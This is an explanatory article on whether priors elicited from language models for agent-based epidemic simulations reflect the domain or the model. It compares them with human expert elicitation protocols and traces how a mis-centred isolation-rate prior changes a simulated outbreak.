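# Language-model estimates as priors in agent-based simulation: do they describe the domain or the language model?

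## Agent-based simulations, their parameters and what a language model is asked for

An agent-based simulation is a computer program that represents each member of a population as a separate agent. At every time step, each agent follows coded rules to respond to its surroundings, and its response changes the surroundings of other agents. An agent is usually a person, but *An open-data-driven agent-based model to simulate infectious disease outbreaks* also allows for organisations and nation states. Researchers use these simulations to study epidemics, housing markets and evacuation plans, where outcomes arise from many small interactions and a real experiment would be difficult or unethical.

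The rules in an agent-based simulation contain numbers that often nobody has measured. Modellers have long searched the literature or asked human experts for them. Some now ask a large language model, an AI system that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text, and treat its answer as knowledge about the world. It may be that, or it may reflect a habit of the language model that would produce much the same answer whatever the world was like.

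### An epidemic with one unknown number

Take a disease that spreads through a simulated town. In *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024), Chopra, Kumar and colleagues simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic with a standard rule of infection, which will do for the town as well. Agent $i$ catches the disease in time step $t$ with probability

$$p_i(t) = 1-\exp\left(-\frac{\beta S_i}{n_i}\sum_{j} I_j(t)\right)$$

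Here $n_i$ is the number of the agent's contacts, $S_i$ is its susceptibility, and $I_j$ is 1 for an infected contact and 0 for a healthy one. The effective contact rate $\beta$ measures how readily the disease passes between people who meet. A further rule keeps an agent who becomes infected at home with probability $c$. An agent at home infects nobody, so it drops out of the sum. With $\beta = 0.5$, full susceptibility and two infected contacts out of ten, an agent has a 9.5% risk of infection per step. If one of the two stays at home, the risk is 4.9%.

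Both $\beta$ and $c$ are parameters, numbers that the modeller sets before the run and that stay fixed while the agents' states change. *Situating agent-based modelling in population health research* (Silverman, Gostoli and colleagues, 2021) explains that an infection spreads if each infected person causes more than one new case on average, and dies out if they cause fewer than one. Isolation lowers that average, so near the threshold a small error in $c$ can change whether the simulated outbreak spreads or dies out.

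The usual advice, as in *Digital data analysis in infodemiological studies*, is to take parameters such as $c$ from surveys, reviews and surveillance, or to state and justify an assumption where no evidence exists. Evidence exists for COVID-19 in the United Kingdom, but it does not give a single value for $c$. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) pooled 37 national surveys. Of the people with symptoms, 42.5% reported that they had not left home in the first ten days. Counting outings after the ten days as well lowered the figure to 20.2%. About 70% of people without symptoms said that they would isolate fully if they fell ill.

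*Coronavirus and self-isolation after testing positive in England* (2021), an Office for National Statistics survey of people who had tested positive, puts full adherence at 78%. *Understanding adherence to self-isolation in the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that 63% of 250 people advised to isolate in the first months of the pandemic never went out. These figures need not contradict each other, because they come from different periods and measure different things. Definitions vary in whether people had symptoms or a positive test, whether any outing counted or only a forbidden one, and whether the measure was intention or behaviour. The phrase "probability that an infected person isolates" fits all of them.

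### Prior, posterior and two kinds of calibration

A modeller who does not know $c$ can still say how plausible each value is. A distribution of this kind, set down before the data come in, is a prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data, say daily hospital admissions, if $c$ had a given value. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution that holds after the data:

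$$p(c \mid \text{data}) \propto p(\text{data} \mid c)\; p(c)$$

Van Doorn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2020), in *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis*, explain that in the update from prior to posterior, values that predicted the data relatively well become more plausible and values that predicted them badly become less plausible. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. A 95% interval for a prior is defined the same way.

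*Large Population Models* (2025) notes that the likelihood cannot be computed for most agent-based simulations. Approximate Bayesian computation avoids the need for it, and *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025) applies this method to an epidemic simulation. The modeller draws a parameter value from the prior, runs the simulation (or a fast statistical stand-in for it), and keeps the value if the output resembles the real data. The kept values approximate the posterior. A value never drawn from the prior cannot be kept, even if its output would have matched the data well.

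Coverage is the share of stated intervals that contain the true value, measured over many quantities whose true values are known. If about 95% of the stated 95% intervals contain the truth, the stated uncertainty is calibrated. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, measured coverage for regression coefficients, which express how strongly one variable goes with another. The 95% intervals they obtained from language models contained anywhere from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients.

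In the simulation literature, "calibration" more often has a second meaning, the search for parameter values that make a simulation's output agree with real data. Chopra and colleagues use the word this way, as does *Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (2026), where a language model proposes the values and gives a written reason for each attempt. "Fitting" is a clearer word for this search, since a simulation can fit the data closely and still have badly calibrated uncertainty.

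*Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) applies another check, simulation-based calibration, to a simulated financial market. The analyst draws a parameter value from the prior, simulates data with it, computes a posterior from those data, and repeats. If the computation is sound, the average of the posteriors matches the prior. This is calibration in the statistical sense, but it tests only the computation. The "true" values come from the prior, so a prior that is quite wrong about the world still passes.

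### From a question to a spread of outcomes

Elicitation, the process of getting a prior from a respondent, begins with a description of the parameter. *Distribird* (Süli, Eigner and Hollós, 2026) presents a tool that assembles priors from published literature. A request to the tool consists of the parameter's name, a description in ordinary language, a unit, the context of use and any physical limits. For $c$, the limits are 0 and 1. Most of the detail has to come from the context, which must specify the disease, the population, the months and whether walking the dog counts as leaving home.

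Some prompts ask the language model for a distribution. In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) wrote a detailed prompt for a study of heart disease. They told the language model to act as an expert in biostatistics and cardiovascular epidemiology and listed every variable with its unit. They then asked for at least two sets of priors, one moderately informative and one more cautious, with a justification for each parameter and a confidence score for each set. Zou and Liu used a shorter prompt that asks for a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason.

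Suppose the answer for $c$ is Beta(55, 45). A Beta distribution covers the range from 0 to 1, and its two numbers behave roughly like counts, here 55 people who isolated and 45 who did not. The centre is 0.55 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.65. This answer implies about as much knowledge as observing a hundred people would provide. Beta(5.5, 4.5) has the same centre but implies only a tenth as many observations, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.26 to 0.83. The narrow interval contains one of the five British figures above (20.2%, 42.5%, 63%, about 70% and 78%), and the wide interval contains four.

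The modeller then draws, say, a thousand values of $c$ from the distribution, runs the epidemic once for each, and records how many agents fall ill in total. Infection in the simulation is random, so two runs with the same $c$ differ, and a careful modeller repeats each value several times to separate the spread due to chance from the spread due to $c$. Cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the totals leaves the range of outcomes that the prior implies. Statisticians call the distribution of these totals the prior predictive distribution. Riegler and colleagues describe using it to test whether the prior and the real data are in conflict, which they are if the real data look nothing like the simulated data.

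If there are real data, the modeller uses them to update the prior, and with enough data of the right kind a poor prior should matter less and less. Chopra and colleagues point out that a reproduction number alone is not enough to tell whether many cases come from people who meet a lot or from a virus that passes easily. In the town, similarly, a high $\beta$ with a high $c$ can produce nearly the same curve of cases as a low $\beta$ with a low $c$. When it does, the data constrain the combination, but the estimate of $c$ still depends on the prior. A simulation of a policy that acts on $c$ alone, such as sick pay, then relies on the prior more than the good fit suggests.

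The prior's other use involves no data. *LLM-Elicited Priors for Model Predictive Control* is a project on controlling new pathogens, for which historical data are scarce by definition. A language model supplies plausible causal structures, parameter ranges and scenarios, and a control program uses these to choose restrictions before surveillance data accumulate. The prior can be updated later, but until then any error in $c$ directly affects the forecast, and a prior that is too narrow makes the forecast look more certain than it is.

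### Numbers before the run, or decisions during it

Most published work that combines language models with agent-based simulations uses the language model inside the simulation, not to estimate parameters beforehand. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) reviews 22 studies, 20 of which used a language model in the implementation of the simulation, mostly to power the agents. In *The Epi-LLM Framework* (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, 2026), for example, a language model receives a prompt once per simulated day with each agent's health, the symptoms around it and its score in an epidemic game, and returns a decision to quarantine or stay active. Different language models produced different epidemics. Such a simulation has no $c$ that someone stated in advance. The share of agents in isolation emerges day by day, and rewording the prompt may shift it. An elicited $c$, by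 contrast, is a line in the code, where a sceptical colleague can find it, dispute it and replace it.

Some methods fall in between. Chopra and colleagues give the language model a person's sex, age, region and income, along with local case numbers, and ask for a yes or no answer on whether this person chooses to isolate at home. They repeat the question and use the share of yes answers as the probability for every agent of that type. This produces a $c$ from repeated role play rather than from a question about how often people isolate. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), Mao, Li and colleagues have language models re-estimate people's contacts every week as the epidemic and the policies change. *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models* (2026) limits the language model to behavioural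 rubrics and scenario definitions, on the grounds that direct substitutes for human behaviour bring hallucination, bias and weak validation.

Evidence about one of these uses does not necessarily apply to another. Mao, Gandhi and Gutfraind (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Informed LLM Selection for Generative Agent-Based Models*, tested three language models on known associations among people who inject drugs, such as the one between homelessness and injecting in public. The language models gave the right direction for 82–93% of the associations when asked directly, but the behaviour they generated for individual people showed the right direction for only 46–68%.

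### Recalled, derived or default

A language model might return Beta(55, 45) as a prior for $c$. This prior carries information about the domain if it would have changed in the right direction had the people in question behaved differently and had surveys, news reports and the rest of the written record reflected the difference. If the model would have returned the same distribution anyway, the prior is information about the language model.

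A language model can arrive at an answer in three ways, the first of which is recall. The surveys of isolation in Britain are public, and a language model trained on text about them may reproduce one of the figures or a blend of several. This can be useful, but the figure may be based on a different definition of isolation, and a modeller who later fits the simulation to the same survey counts its data twice, once in the prior and once in the fit.

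The language model may derive its estimate from related facts. For a new disease there is no survey to recall, but much is known about sick pay, crowded housing and how people behave when their symptoms are mild, and an estimate could follow from that. Zou and Liu tested derivation with problems such as the pressure drop in a pipe, where the prompt left out the formula and no published text contained the coefficients. The language model gave every relevant coefficient the right sign, but the magnitudes were off. This result offers little reassurance about $c$, because $c$ is a probability and only its magnitude can be wrong.

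The estimate may instead be a default answer. When Zou and Liu replaced the names of the variables with labels such as "feature_1", Claude Opus 4.7 returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every coefficient on every draw. A default of zero is easy to recognise. But a model might give a probability of something like "a little over half" whenever it is asked whether people follow a rule, and that default would look like a considered estimate. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) study such built-in expectations directly in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*. They chained successive inferences by GPT-4 to sample the prior it implicitly uses, and found that the results qualitatively resembled human priors.

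This resemblance adds to the difficulty, because a number seems plausible when it agrees with what the reader expected. A language model has absorbed the expectations of many writers, so it will tend to produce plausible numbers whether or not it has information about the case. It could arrive at 0.55 by recall, derivation or default. It could also combine these, taking the centre of a prior from a real survey and adding a width that has no particular source.

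Asking a language model for its reasons does not show whether its prior describes the domain. The models that Riegler and colleagues questioned referred convincingly to the Framingham Heart Study and other real sources, yet many of their moderately informative priors were too narrow and agreed poorly with the data. Süli and colleagues asked language models for priors on quantities that have no sound answer, such as invented parameters and tuning constants internal to a piece of software. A single prompt still produced a confident prior in 11 of 30 cases.

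Accuracy on a single parameter also doesn't show whether an estimate describes the domain or the language model. If the true $c$ happens to be 0.55, a model that answers 0.55 by default will be exactly right, but it will give the same answer for a country without sick pay or a disease that feels like a mild cold. An estimate based on knowledge of the domain should change between those cases. Even if it does, that knowledge may be recall rather than understanding, and Zou and Liu concede that removing the names can't distinguish the two.

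## How parameters are elicited from human experts

It can also be unclear where a human expert's estimate comes from. An epidemiologist who puts $c$ at 0.55 may know the surveys, or may just feel that slightly more than half of people do what they are told. Psychologists began to catalogue the errors in such judgements in the 1970s. Statisticians responded with protocols, fixed procedures for questioning experts and combining their answers into one distribution. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) compares the three that the European Food Safety Authority recommends: the Sheffield framework, Delphi and Cooke's classical model.

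### The Sheffield framework

The Sheffield framework (SHELF) brings together about four to eight experts and a facilitator who is an expert in elicitation. O'Hagan, who helped to develop it, ran a SHELF workshop in July 2014 for a UK Department of Health project on the demand for care in 2035. Five experts judged how the rate of long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, would change among people aged 85 and over. They spent the morning on training, a practice question and the evidence dossier, and began the elicitation at 14:15. The dossier collects the relevant data so that nobody relies only on what comes to mind first.

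In the first round, each expert privately writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value. The facilitator then asks the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside this range. If the expert could believe it, the range is too narrow. The expert next gives a median, which the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and then quartiles, which divide each half into two equally likely parts. For $c$, an expert might give a range of 0.2 to 0.9, a median of 0.55 and quartiles of 0.45 and 0.65. These values are close to the wide Beta(5.5, 4.5) prior.

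The questions about the extremes come before the one about the median because people who state a best guess first tend to stay too close to it when they add an interval. Starting with the extremes makes them think about the whole range, and the two extremes pull their median estimate in opposite directions.

The facilitator then reveals all the answers, and the experts argue about the differences. Next, they judge what a rational impartial observer would believe after seeing their answers and hearing the discussion, though they don't have to agree with each other. For this second round, the facilitator can pick three values and ask how likely the truth is to lie above or below each, because experts asked for a median again might haggle over their original medians. Software finds a standard distribution that roughly matches the group's answers, and the experts check it. The facilitator of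 the 2014 group pointed out that the curve ruled out any fall of more than 2%, and the experts accepted it.

SHELF also requires a written record of every step. The 2014 record shows that the group gave a probability of 0.2 to a rise of more than 4%, although only one expert had individually put it below 0.25. The experts had reasons for this, but the record omits them, and O'Hagan concedes that a reader will rightly wonder whether the final judgement is defensible.

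### Delphi

Delphi usually involves no meeting. The experts answer separately and anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, and the experts revise their own in one or more further rounds. A formula, such as a plain average, then combines the final distributions. In classic Delphi, experts gave only estimates, but the European Food Safety Authority adapted the method so that they give the same range, median and quartiles as in SHELF. Researchers have since run Delphi with panels of language models.

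When answers are anonymous, a junior expert cannot defer to a senior colleague. But misunderstandings are harder to notice when experts work alone. In the Authority's first attempt at its new version, the experts received detailed instructions by email, and their answers showed that they had not read or not fully understood them. A variant called IDEA adds a discussion between two private rounds. According to Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, a few IDEA datasets suggest that experts stay close to their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change them.

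The formula for combining experts' estimates also needs to be chosen carefully. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, give the example of two experts whose 90% intervals run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives an interval from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the originals but where neither expert expects the true value to be. Averaging the two distributions instead gives weight to both original intervals.

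### Cooke's classical model

The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed at Delft University of Technology in the late 1980s, tests how well each expert estimates, which SHELF and Delphi in their usual form do not. The experts work alone and answer two kinds of question. Target questions ask for the quantities on which the modeller needs a prior. Seed questions have true answers that the analyst knows or will soon learn, but that the experts do not know. For both kinds, the experts usually state the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Each expert's performance on the seed questions determines how much their answers to the target questions count.

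The best seeds concern figures that are about to be published. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, suggest asking experts in November about vaccination rates that the World Health Organization will publish in December. For $c$, a seed might be the share of people who isolated, as measured by a regional survey that has not been published yet. Past data from a neighbouring subject are the last resort. Ten seeds are common, but Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15.

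An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers to each seed question into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the true value falls into them with probabilities $p = (0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05)$. Let $s_1, \dots, s_4$ be the shares of the $M$ true values that actually fell into each bin. The calibration score is

$$\mathrm{Cal} = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ \ge\ 2M\sum_{l=1}^{4} s_l \ln\frac{s_l}{p_l}\right)$$

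where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard yardstick for the gap between observed and expected counts. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

A calibrated expert can still be useless, for example by giving enormous intervals. The information score therefore measures how far the expert's distribution is from a flat one:

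$$\mathrm{Inf} = \sum_{l=1}^{4} p_l \ln\frac{p_l}{r_l}$$

Here $r_l$ is the share of the possible range that bin $l$ covers. The analyst averages this score over the seeds and multiplies it by the calibration score. Each expert's weight is their product divided by the sum of all the experts' products.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions about percentages. Expert A's percentiles are typically 35, 55 and 75, and expert B's are 45, 55 and 65.

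| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.002 |
| Weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

B's intervals are half as wide as A's and have twice the information score, but they contain only four of the ten true values, while A's contain eight. The combined prior for $c$ is therefore almost entirely A's. Each expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, and calibration affects it far more because calibration scores vary over many powers of ten, whereas the information scores of 322 experts that Hanea and Nane examined all lay between 0.25 and 3.81. Analysts can also set a minimum calibration score, and a minimum of 0.05 would give B no weight.

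The calibration score is coarse, however. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who gave identical intervals but scored 0.83 and 0.39. Their answers differ only in four medians, which the lower-scoring expert got exactly right. An exact hit counts towards the bin below the median, which makes this expert's counts look lopsided and lowers the score. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into such a difference.

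### How well human experts do

Human experts are often badly overconfident. O'Hagan mentions studies in which experts' 95% intervals contained the true value perhaps only 65% of the time. In a reliability assessment for the Australian Department of Defence, the average expert's 90% intervals contained it 36% of the time. Cooke and colleagues analysed 516 experts in 49 studies, and only 133 passed the 5% threshold for calibration. Hanea and Nane found that a similar share, 27%, passed among 322 experts from older studies. Overconfidence may not explain all of these failures, because experts can also fail by being consistently too high or too low.

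One explanation for overconfidence is that people can't judge small probabilities. O'Hagan asked participants in a training course to imagine a taxi ride to Heathrow that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident of not exceeding, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups' answers averaged about 90 minutes. The sample was small, but the result supports SHELF's use of quartiles rather than the 5th and 95th percentiles that Cooke's method depends on. Researchers may also cause some of the measured overconfidence if they tend to pick quantities with surprising values.

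Anchoring, the pull of a number a person has just seen, also affects probability judgments. O'Hagan asked roughly 180 course participants how likely it was that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and how likely that it had counted more than 2 million. Participants who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both questions. This pattern held in all ten courses, except for a reversal on one question in one course.

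Experts who trained on the same textbooks and read the same papers can also make the same errors, and adding more such experts does not remove those errors. O'Hagan's checklist for facilitators includes the reminder that "Two people giving the same argument doesn't make it twice as valid." Discussion can make experts' answers even more dependent on each other, and Hanea and colleagues note that research has not established how much interaction is too much. They advise choosing people who differ in knowledge, experience, age and gender, and note that credentials and peer recommendations do not predict good judgement.

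Since experts differ so much, weighting them by score seems sensible. Cooke and colleagues first tested whether the differences were more than luck by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels' scores, compared with the two or three studies expected by luck alone.

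It is less clear whether weights based on some questions help with others. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked this and also whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly. To test the first, he left out one seed question at a time, computed the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Cooke (2008) reports in *Response to discussants* that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of Clemen's 14 studies. If either method were equally likely to win each study, performance weights would do at least this well about one time in five.

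Cooke suspected that the test was unfair, because leaving out a seed raises the weight of the experts who got that seed wrong, and the weights are then tested on that same seed. He instead split the seeds in each of 13 studies into halves and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If each comparison were a coin flip, 20 or more wins would occur about once in 200 times (Cooke's figure, 0.0012, is the chance of more than 20 wins). The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, since the 26 comparisons come from only 13 panels.

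Cooke and colleagues, who are proponents of performance weighting, later repeated the exercise with 49 studies, using 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights had a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 studies. The gain came from narrower distributions, while calibration was slightly worse, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. O'Hagan adds that such tests only show how well the weights predict the answers to more seed questions, not the quantities the study was about.

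The evidence for combining experts at all is stronger. In Hanea and Nane's study, 73% of individual experts scored below 0.05 for calibration, but only 6.7% of the combined distributions did, counting equal-weighted and performance-weighted combinations together. This is partly because mixing the distributions of experts who disagree produces a wide distribution. Hanea and colleagues know of no large experiment that compares the SHELF, IDEA and classical model protocols.

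### Experts and simulated behaviour

Experts can supply the structure of an agent-based simulation as well as its parameter values. Smajgl, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Characterising behaviour of human agents*, break the task of describing agents into steps. The modeller first identifies classes of agents that go through the same sequence of actions, then specifies the agents' attributes, such as age, and the parameters of their behaviour, such as the probability of an action. If necessary, the modeller groups similar agents into types and scales them up to the whole population. Smajgl and colleagues arrange the methods, which include surveys, interviews, field experiments, role-playing games and expert knowledge, into twelve sequences that suit different populations and data.

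Expert knowledge is an option for the first step in all twelve sequences, but it is an option for behavioural parameters such as $c$ in only five. One of the five is for cases where the modeller can't reach the people concerned. Smajgl and colleagues consider experts less suitable than interviews or role-playing games for large populations with very varied behaviour and no representative sample. They also warn that scaling up a sample proportionally can under-represent minorities whose behaviour decides the outcome, such as free riders. A single $c$ for the whole town could hide a similar minority, such as people who go to work with a fever.

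Smajgl and colleagues complain that modellers often do all this ad hoc and without enough transparency. Elicitation is also often poorly reported in health modelling, where most of the simulations are not agent-based. *Use of expert knowledge elicitation to estimate parameters* (Hadorn, Kvizhinadze and colleagues, 2014) found at least one parameter from experts in 57 of 100 randomly selected health economic models. A later systematic review covered 152 health modelling studies that took input probabilities from experts. Only 40 explicitly reported details of the elicitation, and they averaged only 9 out of 16 for reporting quality. The other 112 said little about it, and 47 of them gave no information on how the estimates were obtained.

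Poor reporting affects the comparison with language models, because a language model's estimate will often replace an undocumented guess rather than the result of a SHELF workshop. Some poorly reported elicitations may still have been sound.

Some parameters, such as $\beta$, are hard to ask about because nobody observes them directly. Cooke and colleagues recommend describing a thought experiment, a measurement that would be possible in principle. For example, the modeller could ask for the daily risk of infection for a person with two infected contacts out of ten. If a time step is one day, an answer of 9.5% implies $\beta = 0.5$ under the town's infection rule. The conversion relies on that rule, so a good answer can still produce a bad parameter if the rule is wrong. Good seeds are also hard to find for a quantity that nobody measures.

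Parameters can also depend on each other. A more infectious disease may frighten more people into staying at home, in which case a high $\beta$ makes a high $c$ more likely. If their priors are separate, the simulation will run with combinations that the expert finds implausible. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for public health modellers, therefore advises building such dependencies into the model.

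A SHELF facilitator can ask how likely the two parameters are to be both above or both below their medians. If the parameters are independent, the probability is 0.5. A probability of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59 in a Gaussian copula, the joint distribution SHELF uses here. O'Hagan considers such methods unreliable for more than four or five quantities.

It is often easier to redefine the quantities so that the experts judge them to be independent. The 2014 workshop required an estimate of the number of long-term conditions in 2035, which is the product of the current rate, the change in the rate and the future population. Data existed for the current rate and the future population, so the experts had to judge only the change in the rate.

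Running a full expert elicitation for every parameter is impractical when a simulation has dozens of them. The European Food Safety Authority suggests starting with a rough best guess and range for each parameter, varying each one separately within its range, and saving the full elicitation for those that change the result most. Varying parameters one at a time can miss a parameter that matters only in combination with another.

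Experts may also reason backwards from the outcome they expect. Someone who remembers the first wave of an epidemic may choose a $c$ that makes the simulated wave look right. The estimate is then weak evidence of how people behave. If the modeller fits the simulation to the same wave, those data count twice, and if another part of the simulation is wrong, the expert's $c$ may hide the fault. This concern is based on how simulations work, not on a measured effect, and it applies equally to a language model that has read about the epidemic. A simple precaution with human experts is to elicit the parameters before showing them any output.

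### Which safeguards a language model can supply

A SHELF record lists the experts, their fields and any conflicts of interest, so a reader can judge whether they were the right people to ask. A modeller can record a language model's name, version and prompt, and can repeat the question without the first answer affecting the second. But a reader can't learn from this what the language model learned about the subject, or from whom.

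Independent errors are much harder to get from a language model. All three protocols begin with private answers. Separate runs of a language model are private too, but they all share the same training, and different language models have learned from overlapping text. Human experts share textbooks, but a panel can still include a statistician, an epidemiologist and a director of public health who have seen different things at work.

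A language model will readily write down its reasons, but in SHELF the reasons matter because other experts can challenge them and so change the final judgement. In the study by Riegler and colleagues, nobody was there to challenge the convincing reasons given for priors that were too narrow.

Seed questions are the part of expert elicitation that carries over best to language models. Hanea and colleagues mention 20 questions as a reasonable day's work for an expert, and Hanea and Nane call 100 seeds infeasible in practice. A language model can answer 100 quickly, and the larger number makes the test much stricter. Expert A's 90% intervals contained only 80% of the true values, yet A's calibration score was 0.83, because ten seeds are too few to reveal the problem. With 100 seeds and the same proportions, the score would be 0.03, and A would fail at the usual threshold. Unseen seeds are harder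 to find for a language model, which may recall any published figure, than for a human expert, who has read only a small part of the literature. Safer seeds are figures that appeared after the language model's training ended or that nobody has published.

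## How an error in the prior reaches the simulation's result

Suppose a language model returns Beta(55, 45) for $c$, the share of infected people who isolate, and the true share is 0.35. The prior's mean is 0.55, which is 0.20 too high. The harm this does depends on the prior's width, the data the modeller has to correct it, and how sensitive the epidemic is to $c$. With very little data, even a prior this far off can be better than none.

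### When a wrong prior beats no prior

The simplest case is a single quantity with true value $\theta$, which the modeller can measure with some error. The prior is a normal distribution with centre $m$ and scale $\tau$, so the displacement is $\delta = m - \theta$. The modeller then takes $n$ independent measurements with mean $\bar{y}$. Their errors average zero and have standard deviation $\sigma$. Bayes' theorem gives a posterior whose mean is a weighted average of the prior's centre and the data:

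$$\hat\theta = w\,m + (1-w)\,\bar{y}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n\tau^2}$$

The prior carries as much weight as $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ measurements. Subtracting $\theta$ from both sides shows that the error of the estimate is $w\delta + (1-w)(\bar{y}-\theta)$, and averaging its square over all the data that might have come in gives

$$\mathrm{MSE} = w^2\delta^2 + (1-w)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

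The first term is the squared bias that the prior brings in, and the second is what remains of the noise in the data. A flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, has $w=0$ and an error of $\sigma^2/n$. The informative prior does at least as well if $w^2\delta^2 \le \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1-(1-w)^2\right]$. Dividing by $w$ and inserting its formula reduces this to

$$n\,(\delta^2 - 2\tau^2) \le \sigma^2$$

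Zou and Liu prove this condition for regression coefficients and call it a classical result. If the displacement is no more than about 1.4 times the scale, the left side is zero or negative, so the prior beats a flat one however many measurements there are. If the displacement is larger, the prior loses its advantage once the number of measurements reaches $n^* = \sigma^2/(\delta^2-2\tau^2)$.

If $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.2$, then $n^* = 1/(0.25-0.08) \approx 5.9$. The prior therefore lowers the mean squared error with five measurements and raises it slightly with six, even though it has the weight of 25 measurements. The table compares the prior's mean squared error with that of a flat prior and of a wider prior with the same wrong centre.

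| Measurements | Flat prior | $\tau = 0.2$ | $\tau = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.233 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.111 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.100 |
| 37 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.024 |

The narrow prior does its greatest relative harm at about 37 measurements, where its error is 86% larger than that of the flat prior. With more measurements, the data gradually outweigh the prior. The wider prior never does worse than the flat one. A scale of $\tau = 0.5$ is the best possible here for any number of measurements, because the mean squared error is smallest when the scale equals the size of the displacement. Nobody knows the displacement in advance, but the result implies that the stated width should reflect how far off the centre is likely to be.

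The same algebra applies to $c$. Each observed person either isolates or doesn't, so $\sigma^2 = 0.35 \times 0.65 = 0.2275$. Beta(55, 45) counts as 100 people, so $\tau^2 = \sigma^2/100$, and with $\delta = 0.20$ it stops improving on the raw survey share after about six observed people. Beta(5.5, 4.5) has the same $\delta$ but counts as ten people. Its $2\tau^2$ is 0.0455, just above $\delta^2 = 0.04$, so it improves on the raw survey share at every sample size.

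Outperforming a flat prior is a weak test, however. Zou and Liu also compare the elicited prior with one of the same scale centred on zero, the usual choice for regression coefficients. Both priors pull the estimate towards their centres equally strongly, so the elicited prior does better only if its centre is nearer the true value. Without an elicited estimate of $c$, a modeller might centre the prior on 0.5, which is off by 0.15. The language model's answer is off by 0.20, so at equal widths the prior centred on 0.5 would have done better.

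### From a wrong isolation rate to a wrong epidemic

Let $R_0$ be the average number of people one infected person would infect in a fully susceptible town where nobody isolates. Under the town's infection rule, $\beta = 0.5$ and four infectious time steps give an $R_0$ of about 2. Isolators infect nobody, so the effective reproduction number is $R = 2(1-c)$.

If the town is large and people mix at random, a simple equation gives the share $z$ who eventually catch the disease. Over the whole epidemic, each person faces on average $Rz$ contacts that would infect them. The chance of facing none is $\exp(-Rz)$, and those who face none are the ones who escape:

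$$z = 1-\exp\left(-2(1-c)\,z\right)$$

One solution is always $z=0$. A positive solution exists only if $R$ is above 1, which here means $c$ below 0.5.

With the true $c$ of 0.35, $R$ is 1.3 and about 42% of the town falls ill. With the elicited 0.55, $R$ is 0.9 and there is no large outbreak. Each case brought in from outside leads to about ten cases, including itself, before transmission stops. A health department would prepare for the first forecast but not the second.

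An error of 0.20 doesn't always matter so much. If the true $c$ were 0.65 and the prior's centre 0.85, the simulation would correctly show no large outbreak. If the true $c$ were 0.05 and the prior's centre 0.25, it would show 58% infected instead of 77%, which is too low but still a very large epidemic. The error matters most near the threshold at $c = 0.5$, because just below it each extra percentage point of isolation lowers the infected share by about three and a half points.

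Running the simulation on draws from the prior shows some of the risk of a large outbreak. About 16% of draws from Beta(55, 45) fall below 0.5 and can produce one. But the central 95% of infected shares ranges only from roughly zero to 17%, well short of the true outcome of 42%. With the wider prior, Beta(5.5, 4.5), about 37% of draws fall below 0.5 and the range extends to about 57%, which makes the forecast less precise but includes the true outcome.

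Now suppose the modeller observes 100 infected people, of whom 35 isolate. Updating a Beta prior only requires adding the counts to its parameters, so Beta(55, 45) becomes Beta(90, 110).

| Distribution for $c$ | Mean | 95% interval | $R$ at the mean | Infected share at the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow prior, Beta(55, 45) | 0.55 | 0.45–0.65 | 0.90 | no large outbreak |
| Narrow prior after the survey | 0.45 | 0.38–0.52 | 1.10 | 18% |
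| Wide prior, Beta(5.5, 4.5) | 0.55 | 0.26–0.83 | 0.90 | no large outbreak |
| Wide prior after the survey | 0.37 | 0.28–0.46 | 1.26 | 39% |
| True value | 0.35 | | 1.30 | 42% |

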